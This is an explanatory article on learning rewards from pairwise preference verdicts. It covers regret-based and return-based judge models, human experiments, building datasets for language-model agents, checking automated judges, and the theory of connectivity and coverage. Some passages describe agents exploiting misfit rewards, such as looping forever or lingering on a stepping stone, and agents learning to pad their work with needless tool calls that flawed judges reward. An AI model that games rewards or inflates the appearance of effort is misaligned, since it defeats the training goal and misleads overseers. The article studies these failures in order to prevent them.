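When the judge ranks clips by regret, those with zero regret rank above all others. These clips contain only best actions, and every best action appears in at least one of them, so the learner can identify the best policies from the top-ranked clips. This works even if the judge makes errors, as long as it picks the clip with less regret more than half the time.

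One counterexample for the return model is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that returns 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse it. But a judge who compares returns and never makes a mistake gives the same verdicts in both cases, ranking winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. The agent therefore can't learn from these verdicts whether to gamble, however many it receives.

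The frequency of the judge's mistakes would supply the missing information. Under Bradley–Terry, the judge prefers the safe option to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. These rates are too low to measure in practice. With payoffs a tenth as large, the judge would prefer the win to the safe option 75% of the time for the larger prize and 71% for the smaller, and the safe option to the loss 73% of the time. The agent should gamble if the judge prefers the win to the safe option more often than it prefers the safe option to the loss, and a few thousand verdicts on each pair would usually be enough to tell. That comparison works for any link function because the odds are even. With uneven odds, the answer would depend on the exact shape of the judge's errors, which a formula chosen for convenience may not describe accurately.

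A judge who compares regrets prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even if the gamble loses, and the safe option when the prize is 9. One error-free verdict is therefore enough to show which option is better. However, this judge must already know the odds and the prize, so part of the regret model's advantage comes from leaving the hard calculation to the judge.

The paper tested this on small simulated grids where some risky squares gave a high or a low reward with equal probability, using ten grids for each pair of rewards and 3,000 verdicts per grid. Learning from regret gave a near-optimal policy every time. Learning from returns failed on all ten grids when the risky squares gave 1,000 or −50, with or without random errors in the verdicts. When the rewards were 100 or −1,000, it failed on all ten grids with error-free verdicts but succeeded on all ten with random errors.

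Comparing short clips can fail to identify the best policy even when nothing is left to chance. Suppose an agent can leave a building by the nearest door, with a penalty of 4, or take two steps to another exit. The longer route is better if the penalty is 1 per step, but the nearest door is better if it is 3 per step. An error-free judge who compares the returns of one-step clips prefers the ordinary step to the nearest door in both cases. A longer clip would cover this detour, but a longer detour would cause the same problem.

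In practice, the most troublesome ambiguity is a constant added to every step's reward. The constant cancels when clips of equal length are compared, even if the verdicts contain errors, but it can change which policy is best when attempts vary in length. For example, if each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes each reward 1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. Normalising the fitted rewards picks one constant, but the verdicts provide no evidence for that constant over any other. Regret doesn't have this problem, because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the regrets.

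One remedy is to include clips in which the task ends early and set the reward after the end to zero, which gives the other rewards a reference point. This assumes the judge assigns no value to the time after the task, which may be false if finishing frees the agent for other work.

The discount factor causes a similar problem. It can change which policy is best, but a one-step clip has no later reward to discount, so verdicts based on the returns of such clips contain no information about the discount factor.

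The regret model still did better with limited data, but by a smaller margin. The researchers simulated verdicts on 100 random deterministic grids and fitted each set of verdicts with the model that had generated it. With 30 verdicts, the regret model gave a near-optimal policy on 83 grids and the return model on 73. With 3,000 verdicts, the figures were 96 and 91. The clips in this test were three steps long. In a separate test with error-free verdicts, the two models did about equally well once clips reached 20 steps.

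### What people compare

These results describe what a learner could learn from an ideal judge. To find out what people do, the same researchers recruited 143 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Each step cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin added $1 and a roadblock took away $1. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the run. The instructions gave the workers these amounts and told them to maximise the van's profit.

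Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers discarded data from 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 verdicts from 50 people. The researchers measured how well each model predicted verdicts that were not used to fit it. The table's last column converts the average loss per verdict back into a typical probability.

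| Model of the judge | Loss | Typical probability of the actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return within the clip | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Return, start value and end value, each with its own weight | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicted the verdicts better than return, though neither was very accurate. In the most flexible model, with the weight on return set to 1, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53, whereas exact regret would give 1 and −1. People counted where a clip led almost in full, but adjusted for where it began only about half as much as exact regret does, which may partly explain regret's errors.

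Assuming that some answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models here. This may not hold for an ordinary group of judges, because the filtering had already removed the most careless workers. The gap between the return and regret models may also differ in size elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. Because the grid was deterministic, the study could not distinguish regret from change in expected return.

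The researchers also trained policies on the verdicts. Both models led to near-optimal policies with the full dataset, and the regret model did so more often with small subsets. But the return model depended on the clips that ended early. Without those clips, it scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best policy, while the regret model still scored 0.999.

### Fitting the wrong quantity

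Most training software fits a reward function as if judges compared returns. If they compare regrets, the software instead fits the negative of each step's regret, known as the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that treating the optimal advantage as the reward would be harmless if the fit were exact. The best action in each state would score 0 and all others less, so an agent that maximized its total score would take the best action everywhere. It would also learn quickly, because every mistake would immediately lower its score.

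In practice, the fitted function scores the best actions slightly above or below 0. If the scores around some loop add up to more than 0, the agent can circle it forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared using the fitted function as a reward with choosing the highest-scoring action in each state. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and this bias away from 0 correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of them. Including steps after the end of the task moved the best actions' scores closer to 0 but did not remove the bias.

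They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot as if each reply ended the conversation, which is hard to justify when a good reply sometimes helps three turns later. But if raters compare regrets, their judgments already include the expected effect on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. In their example, an agent in an ordinary state can move to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step, and from there to a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state for a long wait. A judge who thinks ahead rates the stepping stone highly because it leads to the goal. A learner that treats this rating as reward stays on the stepping stone forever, and its average reward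 is −1 per step, the worst possible.

The two analyses differ in what the learner can score. Marklund and colleagues' learner scores each state regardless of what the agent does there, so it can't represent that lingering on the stepping stone is a mistake. Knox and colleagues' learner scores each action in each state. A developer who suspects that judges think ahead should therefore let the fitted function depend on the action.

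A judge who thinks ahead can also be wrong about what will happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A judge who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right will prefer a clip that heads left. A learner that knows the grid better, and assumes that the judge does too, can explain this preference only by inferring a large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its return plus the future return that the judge expects from its last state. The learner fits the reward and the judge's expectations as separate functions, so the mistaken belief affects the expectations and not the reward. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model of the judge that falls between return and regret. It includes expected future return but requires less knowledge of the environment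 than regret does.

### Changing the judge instead of the model

A developer can also try to make judges fit the model the software assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this, mostly on the delivery grid. They showed people each clip's return or regret beside it, taught people to work out that quantity themselves, or changed only the wording of the question. The table shows how often participants' verdicts matched those of an error-free judge following the intended model.

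| Method | Intended model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different task | Return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then judging a different task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
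| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Regret matched people's verdicts better than return did in all four comparison groups, which supports the earlier study. Regret also left less room for improvement.

Showing people the return or regret of each attempt led them to judge by that quantity, but this is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate either one would not need a judge. Training people to judge by return or by regret also worked on the same grid. When they then judged a new task with a spaceship and different rewards, training in returns still had a large effect, but training in regret had none. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and less confidence in their calculations than people trained in returns. They also agreed more often with the rule they had learned, so fatigue is a more likely explanation for the lack of effect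 than disagreement with the rule.

Compared with the plain question "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved verdicts towards return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no measurable effect on agreement with regret. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that regret and change in expected return could differ. There, the decision-making question lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" raised agreement with change in expected return from 67.8% to 69.4%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

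Training people to compare returns made their verdicts fit the return model better but led to poor policies, apparently because the dataset had too few clips that ended early. Adding 50 simulated verdicts on pairs in which one clip reached the goal early improved the results.

Except in the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their statistical tests on individual verdicts. Verdicts from the same person tend to be similar, so the smaller effects are less certain than the test results indicate. This matters little for the effect of training on return, because that effect is large.

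### What to ask a judge

Both clips should start in the same state, because people correct for only half the effect of an unequal start.

Judges should see whole attempts when they have the time, because this removes the difference between return and change in expected return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole attempts for its simulated verdicts, on the grounds that verdicts based on the return within short clips do not match human judgement. However, a verdict on a long attempt gives less indication of which step made it better or worse than the other attempt.

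If the clips have to be short, the question put to the judge should match what the software fits. If it fits regret, "Which do you prefer?" is good enough, because people already tend to judge by regret and rewording the question has not helped. If it fits returns, the question must be about immediate outcomes, and some of the clips must end early. The clips must also be long enough to contain the events that matter, or a judge who follows the instruction will approve of the car heading for the wall.

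The same applies when the judge is a program. A program that adds up the rewards in a clip is comparing returns, so it will always favor that car. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about language models that reason in steps. Automatic judges score their unfinished reasoning by the reward so far, whereas people would judge it by where it is likely to lead.

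When luck can decide the outcome, the instructions should specify whether to judge the outcome or the decisions. Asking about decisions is better if the judge knows the odds, because the judge can then mark a gamble as foolish in a single verdict even though it paid off. If the agent understands the task better than the judge does, as a strong chess program would, the judge can't reliably recognise a good decision, so asking about the final outcome is safer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of verdict in separate datasets. The agent could learn from the outcome dataset that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from the decision dataset that it should not have bought the ticket.

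## Collecting the attempts and the verdicts

After deciding what to ask the judge, a developer chooses which attempts to show it, and in offline training this choice is final.

### Which policies produce the attempts

The simplest way to collect attempts is to run one policy many times. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) assume that a single policy produces both attempts in every pair, along with extra attempts that no judge compares. The extra attempts show how the environment behaves without taking any of the judge's time.

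For a language-model agent, the policy that produces the attempts can be the model that the developer is about to train. The rejected attempts then contain mistakes that the agent actually makes. The MiroMind Team (2026), in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, collected pairs this way for an agent that answers hard questions by searching the web. However, if the policy always fails at a task, none of its attempts can serve as the preferred one. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TriPhysBench*, train agents to answer physics questions about videos. When the current policy has no acceptable attempt at a question, they use a correct attempt saved from an earlier stage of training. That attempt may have come from a stronger model.

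It is tempting to go further and skip the judge, by taking every chosen attempt from a strong policy and every rejected one from a weak policy. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what a learner gets from such data. If the two sources produce their attempts independently, the Bradley–Terry model fits the pairs exactly, and the score it recovers is

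$$R(\tau) = \ln \frac{p_+(\tau)}{p_-(\tau)}$$

Here $p_+(\tau)$ and $p_-(\tau)$ are the probabilities that the strong and the weak source produce attempt $\tau$ from the given start. Pukdee and colleagues mention separate "good" and "bad" sources as a way to ensure that the model applies. But this score measures which source an attempt probably came from, not how good the attempt is. Suppose the strong delivery policy takes the left corridor in 80% of its attempts and the weak one in 20%, and the corridor has no effect on deliveries. Going left then adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ to the score and going right subtracts 1.4. This gap of 2.8 equals nearly three deliveries on the scale used so far. A judge who compares the attempts removes this problem in principle, because equally good attempts then win equally often whichever corridor they take.

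Developers also make rejected attempts by damaging good ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, slightly change the text of a high-scoring attempt but keep its recorded tool calls, so the two attempts differ by one mistake. This stops a learner from relying on style or length. But the two attempts are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model, which is guaranteed to fit when attempts are independent, may not fit such pairs.

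### Shared starts, whole attempts and clips

Both attempts in a pair should start from the same state or, for language models, the same prompt. Sun and colleagues have the attempts share their early turns as well. They keep runs in which the agent's search returned the correct value of some physical quantity, such as the mass of an object, and cut each run at the first turn that uses the value. The policy then finishes the run several times. The attempts in a pair differ only in what the agent did with the value, so the verdict can't depend on a lucky search. However, no pair compares a good search with a bad one, so the agent has to learn to search from other data.

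Clips save the judge's time but can be too short, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of the time working out what was going on. A program that checks only the final answer can't rank a clip from the middle of an attempt, so the pipelines of the MiroMind Team, Sun and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all rank attempts that run to the end.

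### How far apart in quality the two should be

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a verdict on a close pair gives more information about the size of the gap than a verdict on a lopsided pair. For a gap of $d$, each verdict gives $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$ of information, which is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.20 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. After the same number of verdicts, the standard error of the estimated gap is about twice as large for a true gap of 3 as for a gap of 1. At a gap of 5, about half of all runs of 100 verdicts are unanimous and give no finite estimate.

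Close pairs are preferable only if the judge's errors are random, as they are in the model. When two attempts are nearly equal in quality, a judge that prefers long answers will pick the longer one every time, and collecting more verdicts will train the agent more strongly to write long answers. Pairs with a large difference in quality are less vulnerable to such biases, but they teach the agent only obvious distinctions. A dataset needs both kinds, and the judge that the developer has checked most carefully should rank the close pairs.

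### Ties and pairs that cannot be compared

Christiano and colleagues let their judges call two clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. Only the first answer is evidence that the clips are close in quality. The researchers left out the pairs that judges could not compare, because counting them as ties would pull together the scores of clips that might differ greatly.

Discarding ties exaggerates the estimated gaps between attempts. Suppose a judge prefers A in 40% of comparisons, prefers B in 20%, and calls the rest ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 60% of the verdicts and an estimated gap of 0.41. Discarding them gives A 67% and a gap of 0.69.

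Keeping only the pairs on which several judges agree has a stronger effect of the same kind. If three independent judges each prefer A to B 73% of the time, they are unanimous in 41% of cases, and 95% of those unanimous verdicts favour A. The estimated gap rises from 1 to 3. Since this filter triples every gap, it doesn't change which policy has the highest expected score, but it does affect any training method that weighs the scores against something else, such as a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Language models from the same developer may also make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

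### Margin and connectivity

Scores are comparable only if the judge's comparisons link the attempts together. To check this, draw each attempt as a point, and draw a line between two points if the judge has compared them. Suppose an old delivery policy produced A and B, a new one produced D and E, and the judge compared A only with B and D only with E:

$$A \;\text{———}\; B \qquad\qquad D \;\text{———}\; E$$

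This comparison graph splits into two disconnected parts, so collecting more verdicts on the same pairs can't determine the distance between them. The dataset therefore can't show whether the new policy is better than the old one, which is probably what the developer wanted to know.

Comparing B with D would join the two halves. Pukdee and colleagues measure how firmly a dataset ties its scores together with a quantity they call connectivity. Let $e(\tau)$ be the error in an attempt's score, meaning the fitted score minus the true one. Connectivity is the smallest value that the following ratio can take, over all errors that the scoring model could make:

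$$\lambda = \min_{e} \; \frac{\text{average of } \big(e(\tau_1) - e(\tau_2)\big)^2 \text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } e \text{ over the attempts to be scored}}$$

The numerator measures how much an error changes the predicted verdicts, and the denominator measures how much it distorts the scores. A low $\lambda$ therefore means that some error can badly distort the scores while barely changing the predicted verdicts, which makes it hard to detect from the data. In the split graph, adding 1 to the scores of A and B changes neither comparison, so $\lambda$ is zero. When every attempt has its own free score, $\lambda$ corresponds to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how hard a network is to cut in two. For the four attempts, with equal weight on each, $\lambda$ is as follows.

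| Comparisons | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| A–B and D–E only | 0 |
| A–B and D–E, with 1% of verdicts on B–D | 0.04 |
| A–B, B–D and D–E equally often | 0.78 |
| All six pairs equally often | 2.67 |

A single bridge with few verdicts is only slightly better than no bridge. Edited pairs are an extreme case of this weakness. If the judge compares each attempt only with its own damaged copy, the graph consists of isolated pairs, and only the features that attempts share can connect their scores. A graph that splits only by starting state is harmless, and the definition allows for this by measuring the variance separately for each start.

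The other quantity that matters is the margin, the true gap between the two attempts whose order the learner has to predict. The prediction is right whenever the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself. If the average squared error in the gaps is $\varepsilon^2$, then at most a fraction $\varepsilon^2/k^2$ of pairs can have an error larger than $k$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most $C/\lambda$, where $C$ falls as verdicts accumulate and rises with the flexibility of the scoring model. For any threshold $k$, this gives

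$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) \;-\; \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda}$$

Low connectivity can therefore cancel the benefit of a large dataset. Halving the margins worsens the bound's last term as much as cutting connectivity to a quarter. This form of the bound assumes that the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the scoring model can represent the true scores.

In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they drew the rejected item, from nearly always drawing a terrible one to nearly always drawing one of the best. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and high connectivity did not guarantee that it would be good. Choosing the rejected items to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

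They also trained four versions of a simple scoring model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset of language-model replies. They tested all four on held-out pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, after relabelling those pairs with a separate reward model.

| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
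| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, which concentrate on safety, did worse than SHP despite their larger margins. But PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of a test drawn from its own pairs. Four datasets are too few to show how well connectivity predicts accuracy. Connectivity is more useful as a warning, because a developer can calculate it before training and a value near zero means that the verdicts leave some large error unchecked.

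### Coverage in offline training

The dataset must also contain the kind of behaviour that the agent should end up with. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of measuring this. Both ask how much more often a target policy, usually the best one, does something than the dataset shows it:

$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{P_{\text{target}}(s_t = s, a_t = a)}{P_{\text{data}}(s_t = s, a_t = a)}, \qquad C_{\text{attempt}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{P_{\text{target}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{data}}(\tau)}$$

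For example, a delivery route might have 20 junctions, where the target policy always turns left and the policy that collected the data turned left half the time. Each left turn appears in about half the attempts, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2. All 20 left turns appear together in about one in a million attempts, so $C_{\text{attempt}}$ is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576.

When the agent receives a reward after every step, data that cover every step are enough for the usual guarantees, because the agent can learn the value of each step separately. Verdicts on whole attempts can fail to reveal these separate values, even when the data cover every step. Zhan and colleagues prove this with an example that reduces to two junctions. The dataset contains only two kinds of attempt, left then right and right then left. In one possible world, each left turn earns 1 and each right turn earns 0, and in another the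 rewards are reversed.

| Attempt | Return if left turns pay | Return if right turns pay |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right (in the dataset) | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left (in the dataset) | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left (missing) | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right (missing) | 0 | 2 |

The dataset includes both turns at both junctions, but its attempts always tie. Whether the agent should turn left twice or right twice, the judge is equally likely to prefer either attempt in a pair, so the agent cannot learn which route is better from any number of verdicts.

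Zhan and colleagues therefore base their guarantee on whole attempts. Their method keeps every reward function that fits the verdicts almost as well as the best one does. It then picks the policy that compares best with the attempts in the dataset when each policy is judged by the function least favourable to it. This rules out policies that look good only because the verdicts provide little information about them, so the dataset has to cover the target policy but not every other policy the agent might consider. In the worst case, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to $C_{\text{attempt}}$ and with the square of a factor that depends on the largest possible gap in return. That factor is about 22 for a gap of 3 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10, because verdicts on very unequal attempts provide little information.

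This method takes too much computation to run with neural networks. Kang and Oh replace its search through reward functions with a game between the policy and a reward model, which is trained to give the policy low scores while staying close to the rewards fitted to the verdicts. Their version runs on simulated robots and performs about as well as the leading methods they compared it with. Its guarantee still requires coverage of whole attempts.

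Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that this requirement is sometimes stricter than necessary. They assume that an attempt's return is the sum of its rewards, and that the same policy produces both attempts in a pair independently, choosing each action from the current state alone. Under these conditions, and with suitable networks, the data only needs to cover single steps. In the example with 20 junctions, the factor in their analysis is at most the number of steps times $C_{\text{step}}$, which is 40 instead of a million.

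The two results are compatible because Zhan and colleagues' dataset could not have come from one such policy. A policy that turns left half the time at each of two junctions, whatever it did before, also turns left twice in a quarter of its attempts and right twice in another quarter. Comparing those attempts shows which turn is rewarded. The troublesome dataset arises if a developer pools attempts from two rigid policies, one that always goes left then right and one that always goes right then left. It can also arise if a filter removes the attempts that turn the same way twice. So a developer who pools or filters attempts can't rely on the weaker requirement. Keeping some random variation within each policy, and pairing attempts from the same policy, stays closer to the theorem's conditions.

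An agent needs more attempts to learn from verdicts on whole attempts than from step-by-step rewards. Ren and Xie show that when the learner receives only a total score for each attempt, the number of attempts needed grows faster by a factor equal to the attempt's length. The number in their guarantee for pairs grows with length in the same way, apart from constants that depend on the judge.

Training can require far more attempts if an attempt counts as a success only when every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that the number needed can then double with each extra step, even when the data cover every step well. For 20 steps, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate takes at least 262,000 attempts under their bound. Their proof uses success labels, but pairs ranked by success alone do no better, because a verdict on a pair contains no information beyond the two attempts' labels. Almost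 every pair would consist of two failures. The developer therefore needs a judge who can recognise partial progress, or a starting policy that already succeeds fairly often.

### How developers build pairs for language-model agents

Wang and colleagues describe one of the more careful procedures. They used it to build Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs for testing judges, and offer the same recipe for training data. The attempts are runs by language models that use software tools to plan, look things up or recover from errors. The procedure goes as follows:

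1. Run several models on the same task with the same tools, varying the instructions and the random sampling. Add damaged copies of some attempts. About 70% of the attempts are natural runs, 22% contain edits by a language model, and 8% contain errors inserted by fixed rules.
2. Remove runs that crashed or contain malformed tool calls.
3. Have three language models score each attempt from 1 to 5, using criteria written for that kind of task. None of the three may have produced any of the attempts. Take the median.
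4. Review the attempt again if the highest and lowest scores differ by 2 or more, if the judges disagree about a serious fault such as an invented tool result, or if candidates tie. Discard cases that stay unclear.
5. Pair a high-scoring attempt with a lower-scoring one. A difference of 1 makes a hard pair, and 2 or more an easy pair. Balance the pairs for length and for the share of tool output.
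6. Have a judge compare the two attempts directly, and keep the pair only if this verdict agrees with the scores.
7. Have two people judge a sample of the pairs independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

Scores of 2, 4 and 5 have a median of 4, so one harsh judge can't pull the attempt's score down. But the range of 3 triggers a review, in case the harsh judge noticed something the others missed. The direct comparison in step 6 catches cases where a judge scores two attempts 4 and 3 on separate occasions but prefers the second when they are side by side.

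The MiroMind Team use a simpler rule, preferring the attempt with the correct final answer. They decided against rules about the number of steps or the form of the plan because they found that such rules introduce biases and transfer poorly to other tasks. They remove attempts that are repetitive, cut off or malformed, and they require the rejected attempt to give a valid answer too. Otherwise, the agent could learn merely to finish its attempts. Only the chosen attempt must contain an explicit plan, so the agent may learn to write plans whether or not they help.

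By contrast, Sun and colleagues alternate their rejected attempts between wrong answers and missing answers. This makes sense for agents that sometimes call tools repeatedly without ever replying, a fault that training should correct. A chosen attempt must have an answer score above one threshold, and a rejected attempt that does answer must score below a lower one. Attempts in between count as neither. A correct answer must also use the right looked-up value and come with a sufficiently sound solution, which makes it less likely that the agent is rewarded for a lucky guess. Each question can contribute only a limited number of pairs, so that a few questions with many usable attempts don't dominate the dataset.

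### Checking a judge before trusting it

The first check is agreement with people, which needs a baseline because people also disagree with each other. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, two people judged 291 pairs. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.71 on complex planning to 0.86 on refusing unsafe requests, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each side of a pair wins about equally often, they gave the same verdict on about 86% of the planning pairs and 93% of the refusal pairs. If they also erred independently and equally often, each was right about 92% to 96% of the time. These pairs had already passed several filters, so agreement on raw pairs would probably be lower. Kappa shows that the pairs have an answer people can recognise, but it doesn't measure whether the dataset's labels match that answer, so a developer still has to compare them.

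Single language models did much worse on the full benchmark, where guessing would score 50%. The table shows four of the judges. The first three are general language models, and the last is a reward model that scores each attempt separately.

| Judge | Easy planning, one request | Hard planning, several requests | Recovery from errors | Refusing unsafe requests | Tools not needed or missing | Average of all seven groups |
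|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 84.6% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.1% | 47.5% | 67.3% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% | 68.5% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 79.9% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 69.2% |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average of the judges tested, but the averages have a standard error of up to about 1.6 percentage points, so the order of the leading judges could be due to chance. The differences between kinds of task matter more. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did no better than chance on hard planning with several requests. A developer should therefore test a judge on the kind of task it will judge, and test the current model, since newer ones may behave differently. Two hundred pairs with trusted labels are enough to measure an accuracy of 70% to within about 6 points either way.

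Agreement between two language models is easier to measure but proves less. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score the same 2,460 solutions on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88, and for 71% of the solutions they differed by no more than 0.10. The judges agreed least, with a correlation of 0.74, about whether a solution had identified the right quantities and where they came from. GPT-5.5 did not favour its own solutions. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend much on which of the two models is the judge, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

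The next check, which also works on human judges, is to show every pair twice with the order reversed and count how often the verdict flips. Wang and colleagues run each judge in both orders and average the results, which is fair for ranking judges but hides the number of flips. An average accuracy of 70% could come from a judge that never flips and is wrong on 30% of pairs, or from one that is right in both orders on 40% of pairs and picks whichever attempt comes first on the other 60%. Discarding flipped verdicts would remove all of the second judge's errors but none of the first's. Some flips are random, so the developer should also repeat some pairs in the same order for comparison.

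To check whether a judge prefers attempts for their length, the developer can split the test pairs by whether the better attempt is the longer or the shorter one. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs where the longer attempt is better, but only 60% of pairs where the shorter one is, favors longer attempts. The developer should also compare the lengths of chosen and rejected attempts in the dataset. In six of the seven groups in Plan-RewardBench, the average lengths are almost the same. In the group on unsafe requests, the rejected attempts are nearly twice as long on average, so a judge could score higher there just by preferring shorter attempts.

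Signs of effort other than length can also mislead a judge. Wang and colleagues found that judges often marked down direct, correct answers in favor of attempts with needless tool calls. Judges also gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, and weaker judges missed that the user had changed the request halfway through. An agent trained on such verdicts would learn to pad its work. These habits are easy to test, for example by adding a pointless tool call to a good attempt and checking whether the judge prefers the padded version.

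A judge with good average accuracy can still do badly on long attempts, so its accuracy on those needs a separate check. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens, the pieces of words that language models read. Beyond 32,000 tokens it fell sharply, and several judges did worse than chance. Few pairs in the benchmark are that long, so the exact rates are uncertain. Judges that read both attempts together lost the most accuracy, probably because their input is twice as long, so that two attempts of 16,000 tokens each already reach 32,000. Reward models that score one attempt at a time declined more gradually. For agents that run this long, a developer can have the judge score each attempt separately and use direct comparison only for pairs well within the length at which the judge has proved accurate.

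## When no single score explains the verdicts

Suppose a judge compares the delivery robot's attempts many times and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, so they must add up to zero around such a loop. Here they add up to 2.54, so no set of scores can produce these verdicts.

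Fitting software will return scores anyway, and they depend on which pairs the judge saw most often:

| Comparisons | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| A–B ten times as often as each other pair | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B–C ten times as often as each other pair | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 | B, A, C |
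| C–A ten times as often as each other pair | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | C, B, A |

In the second row, the model predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, which is nearly right. It also predicts that A beats C 59% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Collecting more verdicts in the same proportions doesn't correct this. Even a slight excess of A–B comparisons puts A first.

### Pooling judges who disagree

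Most datasets combine verdicts from several judges. Suppose 60% of judges score A above B by 2, and the other 40% score B above A by 5. The pooled share of verdicts for A and the average gap in score are

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5) \approx 53\%, \qquad 0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8$$

The fitted model puts A ahead by 0.12, although B's average score is 0.8 higher. A judge who scores B ahead by 5 already picks B 99% of the time, so a stronger preference could add very few wins to B's total.

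Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single policy for a mixed population should maximise the average score. Adding a constant to all of one judge's scores doesn't change that judge's verdicts, and they show that only a weighted sum of the judges' scores gives the same ranking regardless of which constants are added. They acknowledge that choosing the weights is a social question. Averaging also gives more weight to careful judges, because each judge's fitted scores are in units of that judge's own noise.

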